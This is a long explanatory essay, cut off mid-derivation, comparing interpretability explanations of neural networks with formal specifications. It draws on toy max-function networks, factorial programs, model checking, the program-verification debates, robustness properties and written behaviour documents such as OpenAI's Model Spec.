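# How interpretability explanations of neural networks relate to formal specifications of desired behaviour

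## What do "specification", "explanation" and "derivation" mean for a neural network?

A specification states what a system ought to do, and the system is judged correct or faulty against it. An interpretability explanation describes which internal parts of a trained neural network matter and by what steps they turn an input into an output. When a person writes a program, its specification and explanation are usually closely connected, because the programmer chose each step to meet the specification. In a neural network, a training procedure finds the steps, and the people who run it mostly do not know what those steps are. It is therefore an open question how far one can derive an explanation from a specification, and how far one has to study the network as a biologist studies a cell.

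### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many copies of one simple part, the unit. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant (the *bias*), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A popular choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Units sit in layers, each layer reading the outputs of the one before it, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer computes

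f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that the units put out, their *activations*, change with every input.

Without the ReLU step, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With it, each unit can put a crease in the function where its input crosses zero. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved that ReLU networks compute exactly the functions that consist of finitely many flat pieces joined without gaps.

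To train a network, developers fix the arrangement of layers, start from random weights, and pick a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted outputs on a set of examples. An algorithm then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs get the same score, even if they compute those outputs differently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, and almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

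### What interpretability researchers look for

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better. In their account, researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals, going back to an earlier step when a test fails.

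The first step is hard because a single unit, the obvious choice of part, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that they take to represent something, such as a concept or an intermediate result. A feature may be spread over many units. The field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and Sharkey and colleagues count this among its most significant open questions. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

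Testing relies on *interventions*, in which the researcher changes an internal value and observes the effect on the output. The crudest intervention sets an activation to zero. Activation patching is more careful and takes three runs of the network, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains. Usually, one run uses a normal input and another uses an altered input. The third uses the normal input again, but with one component's activation replaced by its value from the altered run. If the output changes, the component had some causal influence on it. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because a backup route can make a feature look dispensable even when the network uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this point in its survey of the main current method for finding features.

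*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes internally. In practice, researchers tend to measure something narrower by overwriting everything outside a proposed circuit and checking how well the network's outputs are preserved. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equally large circuits in which the circuit that scored higher on this measure reproduced the intact network's behaviour less well. The *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* survey sets a stricter standard by requiring evidence that the proposed variables and dependencies capture computation the original network uses. The stricter sense is the relevant one for comparing explanations with specifications, since a specification already covers the outputs.

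All this assumes that the network contains something for an explanation to be faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, openly assume that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

Sharkey and colleagues write that reverse engineering "identifies the roles of network components", while concept-based interpretability "identifies network components for given roles". A researcher taking the concept-based approach needs a list of roles before looking inside the network, and a specification is one obvious source.

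### Specifications and explanatory models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. Its specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it at set intervals, check each incoming call against it, and refuse any match. If the finished app lets a blacklisted number through, it is broken. In the philosopher Raymond Turner's terms, a text becomes a specification when someone gives it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact".

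An *explanatory model* accounts for a system's behaviour with a simplified description of its parts and how they interact. It too can fail to match the system, but then the description is wrong. For example, if a biologist's diagram of a cell leaves out a working pathway, the biologist corrects the diagram.

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, shows that this difference need not appear in the text itself. In his example, z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and no larger number does. On its own, this definition is a mathematical statement about three numbers. A programmer can also take it as the requirement for a short program, Euclid's method of repeated remainders. The program is correct if, whenever it returns z for the inputs x and y, z is their greatest common divisor. If it returns something else, the programmer keeps the definition and changes the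 program.

Turner then imagines someone who finds the same program on a piece of paper and does not know the language. This person runs it on a series of inputs and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The definition is the same as before, and so is the condition for the program to agree with it. But if the next run disagrees, the person should keep the program and change the guess. Turner calls this difference between the two cases the *direction of governance*.

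The direction can change. An engineer's account of what a client wants begins as a hypothesis, which interviews may correct, and later becomes the standard for the software. Turner also concedes that people revise specifications, for example when the system would cost too much or when the text does not match what the client meant. The direction depends on whether people are prepared to change the description or the thing described when the two differ.

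Formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, uses "specification" in two senses. A *property specification* states one required feature of behaviour, such as "the output never exceeds 1". A *system specification* is a model of all of a program's possible executions, which engineers build from its code. It is a specification in name only, because engineers have to correct the model if it misdescribes the program. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts such structures on a par with scientific models.

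In Turner's example, the guess about the scribbled program describes what the program does but doesn't mention the remainders it uses to do it. That omission matters for neural networks, because an interpretability explanation describes how a network works. Such an explanation therefore usually differs from a specification in two ways. It describes mechanism rather than behaviour, and if it doesn't match the network, the explanation is corrected rather than the network. Either difference can occur without the other. A developer might require a mechanism ("find the larger number by subtracting y from x"), and a network that got every answer right by another route would then be faulty. Or an observer might guess that a downloaded network returns the larger of two numbers, and if it didn't, the guess would be wrong.

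### One specification, three networks

Take the specification "return the larger of x and y". Three small networks meet it exactly:

- Network A computes y + ReLU(x − y).
- Network B computes x + ReLU(y − x).
- Network C computes ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)].

Network A adds ReLU(x − y) to y. If x is larger, the ReLU passes the difference x − y and the total is x. Otherwise, the ReLU gives zero and the total is y. Network B does the same with the inputs swapped. Network C uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. Arora and colleagues describe a network of four units for this identity. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) gives the same identity with x + y left as a plain sum.

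As written, networks A and B pass one input directly to the output without applying a ReLU. If a network's design doesn't allow such shortcuts, a pair of ReLU units can carry the number instead, because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) uses this method, and network C carries x + y the same way.

With x = 3 and y = 5 the three networks run as follows.

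| Network | Inputs to the ReLU units | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| C | 8, −8, −2, 2 | 8, 0, 0, 2 | ½(8 − 0 + 0 + 2) = 5 |

The three networks give the same output on every input, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them, but their internal computations differ. On this input, the only unit in A outputs zero, the only unit in B outputs the difference between the two numbers, and C holds their sum, 8, which neither A nor B ever computes. The explanation "It starts with y and adds any amount by which x exceeds y" is true of A but false of B.

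Bigger versions of the task leave even more room for networks to differ. A network can find the largest of six numbers with a knockout tournament, taking the larger of each pair and then comparing the winners, which needs three hidden layers. Myrisiotis gives a network that needs only two, with 17 and 41 units. It forms twelve of the fifteen pairwise maxima from the outputs of its first layer, then adds and subtracts the absolute values of 39 combinations of them in a pattern based on the symmetries of a hexagon. A computer search found this pattern, and it is hard to see how anyone could have worked it out from the words "return the largest".

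### Three senses of derivation

People use "derived" in at least three senses, and whether an explanation of a network can be derived from its specification depends on the sense.

*Derivation from the specification alone* means deducing the mechanism from the required behaviour with no further facts. This is impossible for "return the larger of x and y", because all three networks meet that specification, and no valid argument from a premise true of all three can end in an explanation true only of A. Infinitely many other networks meet it too, since adding two units whose contributions cancel leaves the output unchanged. The specification does imply further facts about outputs, for instance that swapping x and y changes nothing. Trained networks can use mechanisms that people wouldn't expect from the specification. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to do modular (clock-style)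 addition using a Fourier transform, where a person might have carried digits.

*Derivation with added premises* means deducing internal structure from the required behaviour together with facts about the data, the architecture or the training. For example, suppose a ReLU network with a single hidden layer must output exactly the larger of two numbers, x and y. The graph of this function is two flat sheets that meet in a crease along the line x = y. Each hidden unit can make a crease only along the line where its own input is zero, so some unit must have an input that is zero exactly when x = y. That input must be a multiple of x − y, so every such network must somewhere subtract one number from the other.

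If we also know that the network has just one ReLU unit, plus direct connections from the inputs to the output, then it must be A, B or a rescaled copy of one of them, for example with the weights into the unit doubled and the weight out of it halved. Choosing between A and B would require another fact, perhaps about how training went. The argument also assumes that the network meets the specification exactly for all inputs. A trained network generally meets it only approximately, on some range of inputs, so the deduction would have to allow for error before it applied.

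In *specification as hypothesis*, the researcher uses the specification to think of a mechanism, without deducing it, and then tests the network to support or reject it. Someone who knows only that a network should return the larger number might guess that it works like A. If so, setting the unit that computes ReLU(x − y) to zero on x = 5, y = 3 should lower the output from 5 to 3. This happens in A, but in C the output falls only to 4. B has no such unit, and setting the one it does have to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero on this input. The guess is wrong for B and C, even though both meet the specification it came from.

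*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise treats observed behaviour as data that can inform and constrain hypotheses about mechanisms. The test is harder to set up in a large network than in this example, because the researcher must first say which activations stand for which quantities in the proposed algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a precise account of when a network implements an algorithm, but accepts that some true claims of this kind explain little. If the permitted interventions are complex enough, a network can count as implementing an algorithm that it does not seem to many people to be running.

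### What a derivation would save, and what it could miss

Inspecting a network takes a lot of computation. The leading method for finding features trains an additional small network for each layer studied, and Sharkey and colleagues note that this network typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Deriving an explanation from the specification and a few known facts would avoid much of that computation.

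But any such derivation assumes that the network meets its specification, which is often what is in doubt. Consider a network that computes y + ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − y − 100). It behaves exactly like A as long as x is no more than 100 above y, but given x = 250 and y = 100 it returns 200 instead of 250. Someone who tested it only on numbers between 0 and 100 would find no fault, and would be wrong to derive an explanation from "it returns the larger number". If they read the weights, they would see a second unit with a bias of −100 and ask what it was for.

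Developers of large models have a version of this worry. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim mainly to explain networks' mechanisms fully and has moved towards nearer-term safety work. One reason is a concern that as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only their outputs and written reasoning will become less able to catch problems. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly.

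## How are explanations of ordinary programs obtained from their specifications?

An ordinary program usually comes with a record of how people meant to implement the requirement. The record includes a specification, often a description of the algorithm, and always source code. Anyone explaining the program draws on all of these, so the specification supplies only part of the explanation.

### From a requirement to a running machine

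The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six *levels of abstraction*, which describe the same computing system in more or less detail. The highest level is the intention, which is what someone wants the system for. The specification comes next. The algorithm gives a procedure for meeting the specification, and the source code expresses that procedure in a programming language. A program called a compiler translates the source code into machine code. Execution, the lowest level, is what physically happens when the processor runs the machine code.

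Angius and Tamburrini (2017), in *Explaining Engineered Computing Systems' Behaviour*, follow a small program down these levels. It computes the factorial n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The specification is a recursive definition, which obtains each factorial from the one before:

0! = 1

(n + 1)! = (n + 1) · n!

The programmer implements this with a loop. The program reads n and sets a counter i to 0 and a running product f to 1. While i < n, it adds 1 to i and then multiplies f by i. When the loop ends, the program prints f. For n = 3, f starts at 1 and is 1, 2 and 6 after the first, second and third passes through the loop.

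The compiler turns "repeat while i < n" into two instructions, because the MIPS processor in the example has no single instruction for it. In assembly language, a readable notation for machine code, the first instruction compares the registers (small stores inside the processor) that hold i and n. It puts 1 in another register, t0, if i is smaller, and 0 if not. The second instruction jumps out of the loop if t0 holds 0. In machine code, the comparison is a string of 32 binary digits, some of which select the registers and some the operation. Logic circuits made of transistors carry out the machine code.

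Angius and Tamburrini call this a *what–how hierarchy*. The loop is how the program meets the recursive definition, and it is also what the assembly instructions have to achieve. So each level is a specification for the next one down, and if the two disagree, the lower one has to change. Several algorithms can meet one specification, several programs can express one algorithm, and compilers can translate one program for different processors.

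### Explaining a wrong answer

Suppose the program prints something other than 6 for n = 3. To explain the error, a programmer looks for the highest level that fails to carry out the level above it. Mistakes at different levels produce different wrong answers:

| Mistake | Output for n = 3 | Highest level at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The definition reads 0! = 2, so f starts at 2 | 12 | Specification |
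| The procedure adds i to f instead of multiplying | 7 | Algorithm |
| The loop runs while i ≤ n | 24 | Source code |
| Register t0 is stuck at 0 | 1 | Hardware |

Angius and Tamburrini discuss the wrong definition and the wrong loop test. The addition mistake comes from *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014), which traces errors through the levels of a different factorial program.

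The program outputs 24 because its loop condition is i ≤ n instead of i < n, so the loop runs once too often and multiplies 6 by 4. This completely explains the error. The assembly instructions, registers and voltages also helped to produce the 24, but they only carried out the faulty test, and a different compiler and processor would have produced the same output. Angius and Tamburrini conclude that these details make no difference to why the answer is wrong, and that leaving them out makes the explanation better. This conclusion assumes that the lower levels worked correctly.

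Hardware faults are the exception, because explaining them requires mentioning a physical part. If t0 is stuck at 0, the processor leaves the loop at once and prints 1 for every n, although the definition, the loop and the machine code are all correct. An engineer still rarely needs the full physics. Knowing that a transistor fails to switch between the states that represent 0 and 1 is usually enough, however its voltage changes in between.

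### Model checking

Many programs never deliver a final answer. A microwave oven's controller, for example, keeps responding to whoever uses the oven. Engineers can check whether such a program meets a requirement by *model checking*, an automatic search through a model of everything the program can do. Angius and Tamburrini illustrate this with a textbook example of an oven controller.

The engineer first builds the model, which is the system specification, from the controller's program. The model consists of states and arrows that show which state can follow which. Each state in the oven model records only whether the oven is on, whether the door is closed, whether the oven is heating and whether there is an error, so one state of the model stands for many states of the real controller.

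Next, the engineer writes the requirement, or property specification, as a formula in *temporal logic*, which has symbols for what happens over time. The requirement that the oven, once on, will eventually heat becomes

AG (Start → AF Heat)

"A" means "on all paths", "G" means "at every state along the path" and "F" means "at some point from here on". The formula requires that from any reachable state where the oven is on, every continuation eventually reaches a state where it is heating.

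A search program then follows the arrows through the reachable states, and it can cover them all because there are finitely many. It reports that the formula holds or returns a counterexample, a path that violates the formula. In the oven model, one counterexample is a cycle in which the oven repeatedly comes on but never heats. The oven comes on with the door open and goes into an error state, then the door closes, the error clears, and the door opens again.

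Angius and Tamburrini attribute this path to faulty hardware. An engineer who wants to check only the software can exclude the path with a *fairness constraint*, which restricts the search to paths on which certain conditions keep recurring. Here, the condition is that the oven is on with its door closed and no error, and on those paths it does heat. When a counterexample comes from the software, the engineer uses it to trace the fault to particular lines of code.

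Like a scientific model, a system specification is a hypothesis, in this case about what the code can do. A result about the specification holds for the program only if the hypothesis is correct, so engineers also run the program and compare its behaviour with the specification. Specifications idealise too. For example, the fairness constraint amounts to assuming that the hardware never fails in certain ways, which engineers know is false.

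A model can contain paths that the program never takes. Suppose an engineer models the factorial loop for n = 3 with two states, "counting" for i < 3 and "finished" for i = 3. A round of the loop can lead from "counting" to "finished" or back to "counting", so the model includes a path that stays in "counting" for ever, whereas the real program always leaves after three rounds. If the requirement is that the program eventually prints, the search will return this path as a counterexample. To remove this false alarm, the engineer has to split "counting" into separate states for i = 0, 1 and 2.

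If the requirement is that the program never prints before it has finished, the extra path is harmless because it doesn't violate the requirement. Angius and Tamburrini argue that a model with such paths can still explain why the real system meets a requirement. The drawback is that the model is tailored to that requirement, and nobody can fill in the lower-level details of a path that the real system doesn't have.

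### What the specification contributes

The oven formula covers only whether the oven is on and whether it is heating. It contains nothing about doors or error states, so the engineer needed the program to draw the model.

The definition of factorial also doesn't specify how a program should compute it. The loop counts upwards and keeps two changing numbers, i and f. Floridi and colleagues' program calls itself instead. To find 3! it first computes 2!, which requires 1!, which requires 0!, and it holds three unfinished multiplications in memory until those results are returned. Another program might count downwards, so that its running product went from 3 to 6 and then stayed at 6. All three programs meet the definition, just as three different networks can return the larger of two numbers, so one has to read the code to find out which mechanism a program uses.

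Once the code is available, the specification can do a lot of explanatory work. One style of verification, which *Program Verification* outlines, attaches mathematical assertions to points in a program and then proves that each assertion leads to the next. For the loop, a suitable assertion is that f = i! at the start of every round:

- Before the first round, i = 0 and f = 1, so the assertion is true because 0! = 1.
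- If it is true before a round, it is true afterwards. The round replaces i with i + 1 and multiplies f by i + 1, and (i + 1) · i! = (i + 1)! by the second line of the definition.
- The loop stops when i = n, so the program prints n!.

This proof shows why the program works. The first line of the definition justifies the starting values and the second justifies the loop. An explanation can hardly follow more closely from a specification. Yet the assertion is about i and f, which the programmer introduced and which don't appear in the definition. In the terms used for networks, this is a derivation with added premises. The main added premise is the code, which already sets out the mechanism step by step in a language people can read. A network's weights also determine everything it computes, but nobody chose each weight for a purpose that could be looked up.

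Anyone who explains a program from its specification without reading the code assumes that the program meets the specification, just as they would with a network. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, points out that a program meant to compute one function may compute another and still express an algorithm perfectly well. The loop with i ≤ n, for example, correctly computes (n + 1)!.

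Code is not always enough to explain a program, either. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that people who maintain a program need a shared understanding of it, which they may never have written down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered this understanding more fundamental than documentation or specifications. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how programmers used a numerical algorithm, Reverse Cuthill-McKee, for years because it did far better in tests than the plain version. They knew every step, but did not know why it was better until a later mathematical proof explained it.

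### Do correctness proofs give insight?

De Millo and colleagues wrote their paper to attack program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, retelling it and using it elsewhere, but that nobody does this with the correctness proof of a real program, because such proofs are "long and involved but shallow". They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program meets its specification, but doesn't know the limits within which it will work or what happens beyond them. Forty years later, in *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about the paper but still held that a proof should show why something is true.

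The short proof about the factorial loop does show why the loop works. De Millo and colleagues did not object to proofs of small algorithms like this one, but they denied that large systems are just many small algorithms put together. They cited the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and an estimate that over half the code in real systems consists of user interfaces and error messages.

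They also thought, wrongly, that it was basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes the operating system kernel seL4 as verified in all its functions. He also mentions CompCert, a C compiler with a verified core, in which testers found bugs only in the unverified parts. A program can check these proofs, so people don't have to read them line by line, and a proof checker is small enough to be comparatively easy to verify. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had already objected to the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. In his note on the letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it offered a choice between ignoring verification altogether and a version that only naive enthusiasts defended.

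The complaint about insight has held up better. A machine-checked proof can give strong reason to believe that a program is correct without helping anyone understand it. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, recounts a later round of the debate in which John Dobson and Brian Randell distinguished explanatory reasons, which are why something is so, from evidential reasons, which are why we should believe it. They thought that correctness proofs supply only evidential reasons. That seems too sweeping, since the factorial proof also explains why the program is correct, but it is a fair description of a 20,000-line proof that nobody reads.

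De Millo and colleagues had two further objections, both about the specification. The first is that people start with an informal wish, and no formal proof can show that the specification captures it. Lipton asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Even the factorial example has this problem. Floridi and colleagues specify the factorial of "an integer", which includes −1. Given −1, their program calls itself with −2, then −3, and never reaches 0, where it should stop. Whether the program or the specification is at fault depends on what people wanted. Presumably nobody wanted the factorial of −1, which would put the fault in the specification.

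The second is that a proof that a program meets its specification has value only if people wrote the two independently, but in practice they revise each in light of the other. Similarly, if someone describes a program by paraphrasing its specification, the description will agree with the specification whatever the program does, so their agreement is no evidence that the program is correct.

### From the proof to the physical machine

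In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. He was opposing the computer scientist Tony Hoare's view that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract. But he said that a running program is part of a physical system of causes, and that knowledge of such a system is uncertain. In the case of the stuck register, for example, the machine prints 1 even though the proof about the factorial loop is valid.

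William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young replied that this reasoning would also rule out physics, since physicists prove theorems about mathematical models and apply them to the world. They said verification aimed at accurate prediction, not certainty. The logician Barwise largely agreed. He said a correctness proof is about a model of the computer, and its conclusion holds for the real computer to the extent that the model fits. People need evidence that it fits, which they forget when they confuse the model with the machine, a mistake he called the "Fallacy of Identification". But he thought computers were a favourable case, because people built them and know quite well how they work.

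Some gaps between a proof and the machine can be closed by modelling the machine more accurately, although no model can guarantee that a transistor won't fail. The factorial proof treats f as a whole number of any size, but the MIPS registers hold only 32 binary digits. The correct value of 13! is 6,227,020,800, which doesn't fit. If the processor keeps just the last 32 binary digits of each product, the program prints 1,932,053,504. A model with 32-bit arithmetic would have revealed this problem.

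Paulson therefore thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether, and the developers of seL4 haven't stopped testing. They still test the code whose correctness the proof assumes, the configurations it leaves out, and how fast the kernel runs. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, which the proof cannot establish.

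## What can serve as the specification of a trained network?

The factorial program has code that people can read and a two-line definition that the code must meet. A trained network has no such code, and it is often unclear what definition it should meet.

### From writing code to curating data

Suppose a company wants a network that finds pedestrians in pictures from a car's camera. Of the six levels of abstraction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the intention at the top and the execution at the bottom are still there, but nobody writes an algorithm for telling a pedestrian from a lamp post. The developers write source code that sets up the layers and runs the training, but almost the same code would produce a network that tells sparrows from finches. The network's weights make it a pedestrian detector, and they depend on the training examples.

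*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) describes deep learning as a new way of programming, in which a program is "learned" from large datasets. Developers who want different behaviour therefore mostly change the data. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, they collect more pictures of wheelchair users, check the labels and train again, because there is no faulty line of code to find.

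Errors are also harder to explain in a network. A programmer can fully explain the factorial program's wrong output of 24 by tracing it to the loop test. Devanbu and colleagues point out that it may not be clear whether a network's fault comes from the model or from its dataset.

It is debatable whether a trained network implements a specification, since nobody chose its steps to meet one. In that sense, it can only happen to behave as its developers wanted, and they mostly find out whether it does by experiment.

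Ordinary software often lacks a formal specification too. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) attributes the difficulty of combining learned models to their lack of specifications, but acknowledges that working programmers almost never see the strong formal specifications found in textbooks. Most specifications are informal documentation, and some systems have nothing in writing. Still, even when an ordinary program's specification is vague, a reader can often work out from the source code what the programmer took the task to be.

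### Intention, loss and data

The developers' intention is the final authority on what the network should do. If someone labelled a picture "no pedestrian" by mistake and the network reports the pedestrian, the developers will correct the label, not the network. But intentions have gaps. The developers may never have considered whether a person on a poster or a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian. A proof also can't refer to an intention directly, only to a written statement of it.

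The loss function, by contrast, is exact. "The average loss on these million pictures is below 0.01" is a mathematical statement that one can check by running the network. However, a loss ranks networks but does not set a threshold for acceptable performance, and it covers only the examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report mismatches between training objectives and the properties that people later verify, even when the properties are simple. One likely cause is that a loss is normally an average, so a network can have a very low loss and still fail badly on a few inputs, while a single failure is enough to violate a property that must hold for every input.

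A dataset specifies the desired output only for the inputs it contains. The faulty network that fails only when x is more than 100 above y has zero loss on any correct dataset of numbers between 0 and 100. Such a dataset gives no basis for calling the network's answers for inputs outside that range wrong. That judgment has to rest on what the developers wanted, or on the sentence "return the larger of x and y".

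### Formal input–output properties

A verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a property specification, needs an exact condition P on the inputs and an exact condition Q on the outputs. The property is then

for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The oldest benchmark for such programs, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the angles and speeds of the two, and gives one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". "Straight ahead" can be written as a range of angles, so a verifier can use the property almost unchanged. The property rules out one piece of bad advice but doesn't specify which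 of the other four is best.

For pictures, the usual property is *robustness*, which means that small changes to the input make only small changes to the output. A network f is robust around an input a if

for every x, ‖x − a‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(a)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖ ‖ measures distance and ε and δ are small numbers. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, this amounts to requiring that every picture within ε of a gets the same class as a. The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property covers inputs that are not in the dataset.

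Robustness has the advantage of not requiring a definition of a pedestrian, but this also makes it a weak requirement. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (2019) observes that a robustness proof guarantees only that the behaviour from training is preserved, and there is no specification to show that this behaviour was right. For example, a network that classifies a cyclist as a tree, and still does so after any small change to the picture, is robust around that picture.

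The regions that a robustness proof covers are also small. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares them with the distances between real pictures of handwritten digits. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the annual competition for verifiers mostly uses an ε below 0.2, while two pictures of the same digit differ by more than 0.5. In one example, the nearest of 6,000 training pictures of a 1 is 0.5294 away from the reference picture, but an altered picture 0.2 away is misclassified. Any region large enough to reach the second real 1 would include the altered picture, so the property would be false and even a better verifier could not prove it.

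Ideally, P would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues write that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

### Written behaviour documents

Developers of language models have begun to write long descriptions of the behaviour they want. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft released a draft code of conduct in September 2026. thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes the latest Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. Rules are presumably easier to test than virtues, because a single answer can show that a model broke a rule, while judging its character takes many answers.

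OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes desired behaviour and deliberately leaves out how training produces it. Much of it explains how to resolve conflicts between instructions. Its "chain of command" gives each instruction a level of authority, so a model should follow a user's wishes over a low-level default about tone but not over a safety rule.

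Although OpenAI mainly uses the Model Spec to shape its models, it sometimes revises the document to match them, which is unusual for a specification. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the document. The company also says that the text is in many ways descriptive, and that it usually aims zero to three months ahead of what models currently do.

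The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that it organises the guidance around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and it means more than obeying literally. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may take into account that the person once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Judging whether the model got this right requires knowing what the person wanted, so the written standard refers back to an intention, this time the user's.

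A proof can't refer to the Model Spec as it stands, because words such as "care" have no mathematical definition. OpenAI tests compliance instead. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short prompts that cover 225 clauses of an earlier version. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and a short marking guide. The answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because there are few prompts for such a broad document and the scores aren't weighted by importance.

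One could make the standard exact by defining "compliant" as "the grader gives at least 6". In principle, a proof could then refer to it, but the specification would be a second network's output, and somebody would have to establish that this network grades correctly. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading against human verdicts on sample answers. When the grades and verdicts disagreed, they looked for the mistake in the marking guide, in the grader's application of it and in the human verdict.

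### The missing definition

Developers train a network to find pedestrians because nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures show one. But a proof that the network finds every pedestrian would need that definition. Geng and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, and a project page at Imperial College London calls it "the problem of the missing spec". *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) concludes more generally that learning systems can be verified only for characteristics that people can specify.

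The circularity holds strictly only for complete specifications. The aircraft engineers could state useful properties without defining the best advice for every situation. Learning can also be useful when an exact definition exists, because the definition may be too slow to compute with. The pedestrian case is harder than the aircraft case because of the inputs. The aircraft network receives, as numbers, the quantities needed to express "the other aircraft is straight ahead". A requirement that mentions pedestrians describes the street, but the network receives only pixels, so even a partial requirement has no obvious translation into conditions on the input.

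### From pixels to the things they show

The translation is sometimes possible, and an example in *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, shows what it requires. A car drives in a crosswind along a straight road 6 metres wide. A network receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor, s and p, in metres from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

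This is a requirement on the car, and a verifier for networks can't handle it directly. Daggitt and colleagues first prove, with a program for checking mathematical proofs, that the car stays on the road if the network f has the following property: whenever s and p are both within 3.25 metres of the centre,

|f(s, p) + 2s − p| < 1.25.

The network doesn't receive metres, however. The surrounding program rescales positions from −4 to 4 into numbers from 0 to 1, so that the inputs are x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and x₁ = (p + 4)/8. Substituting these and writing y for the output, one finds that a violation would need x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 and either

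16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

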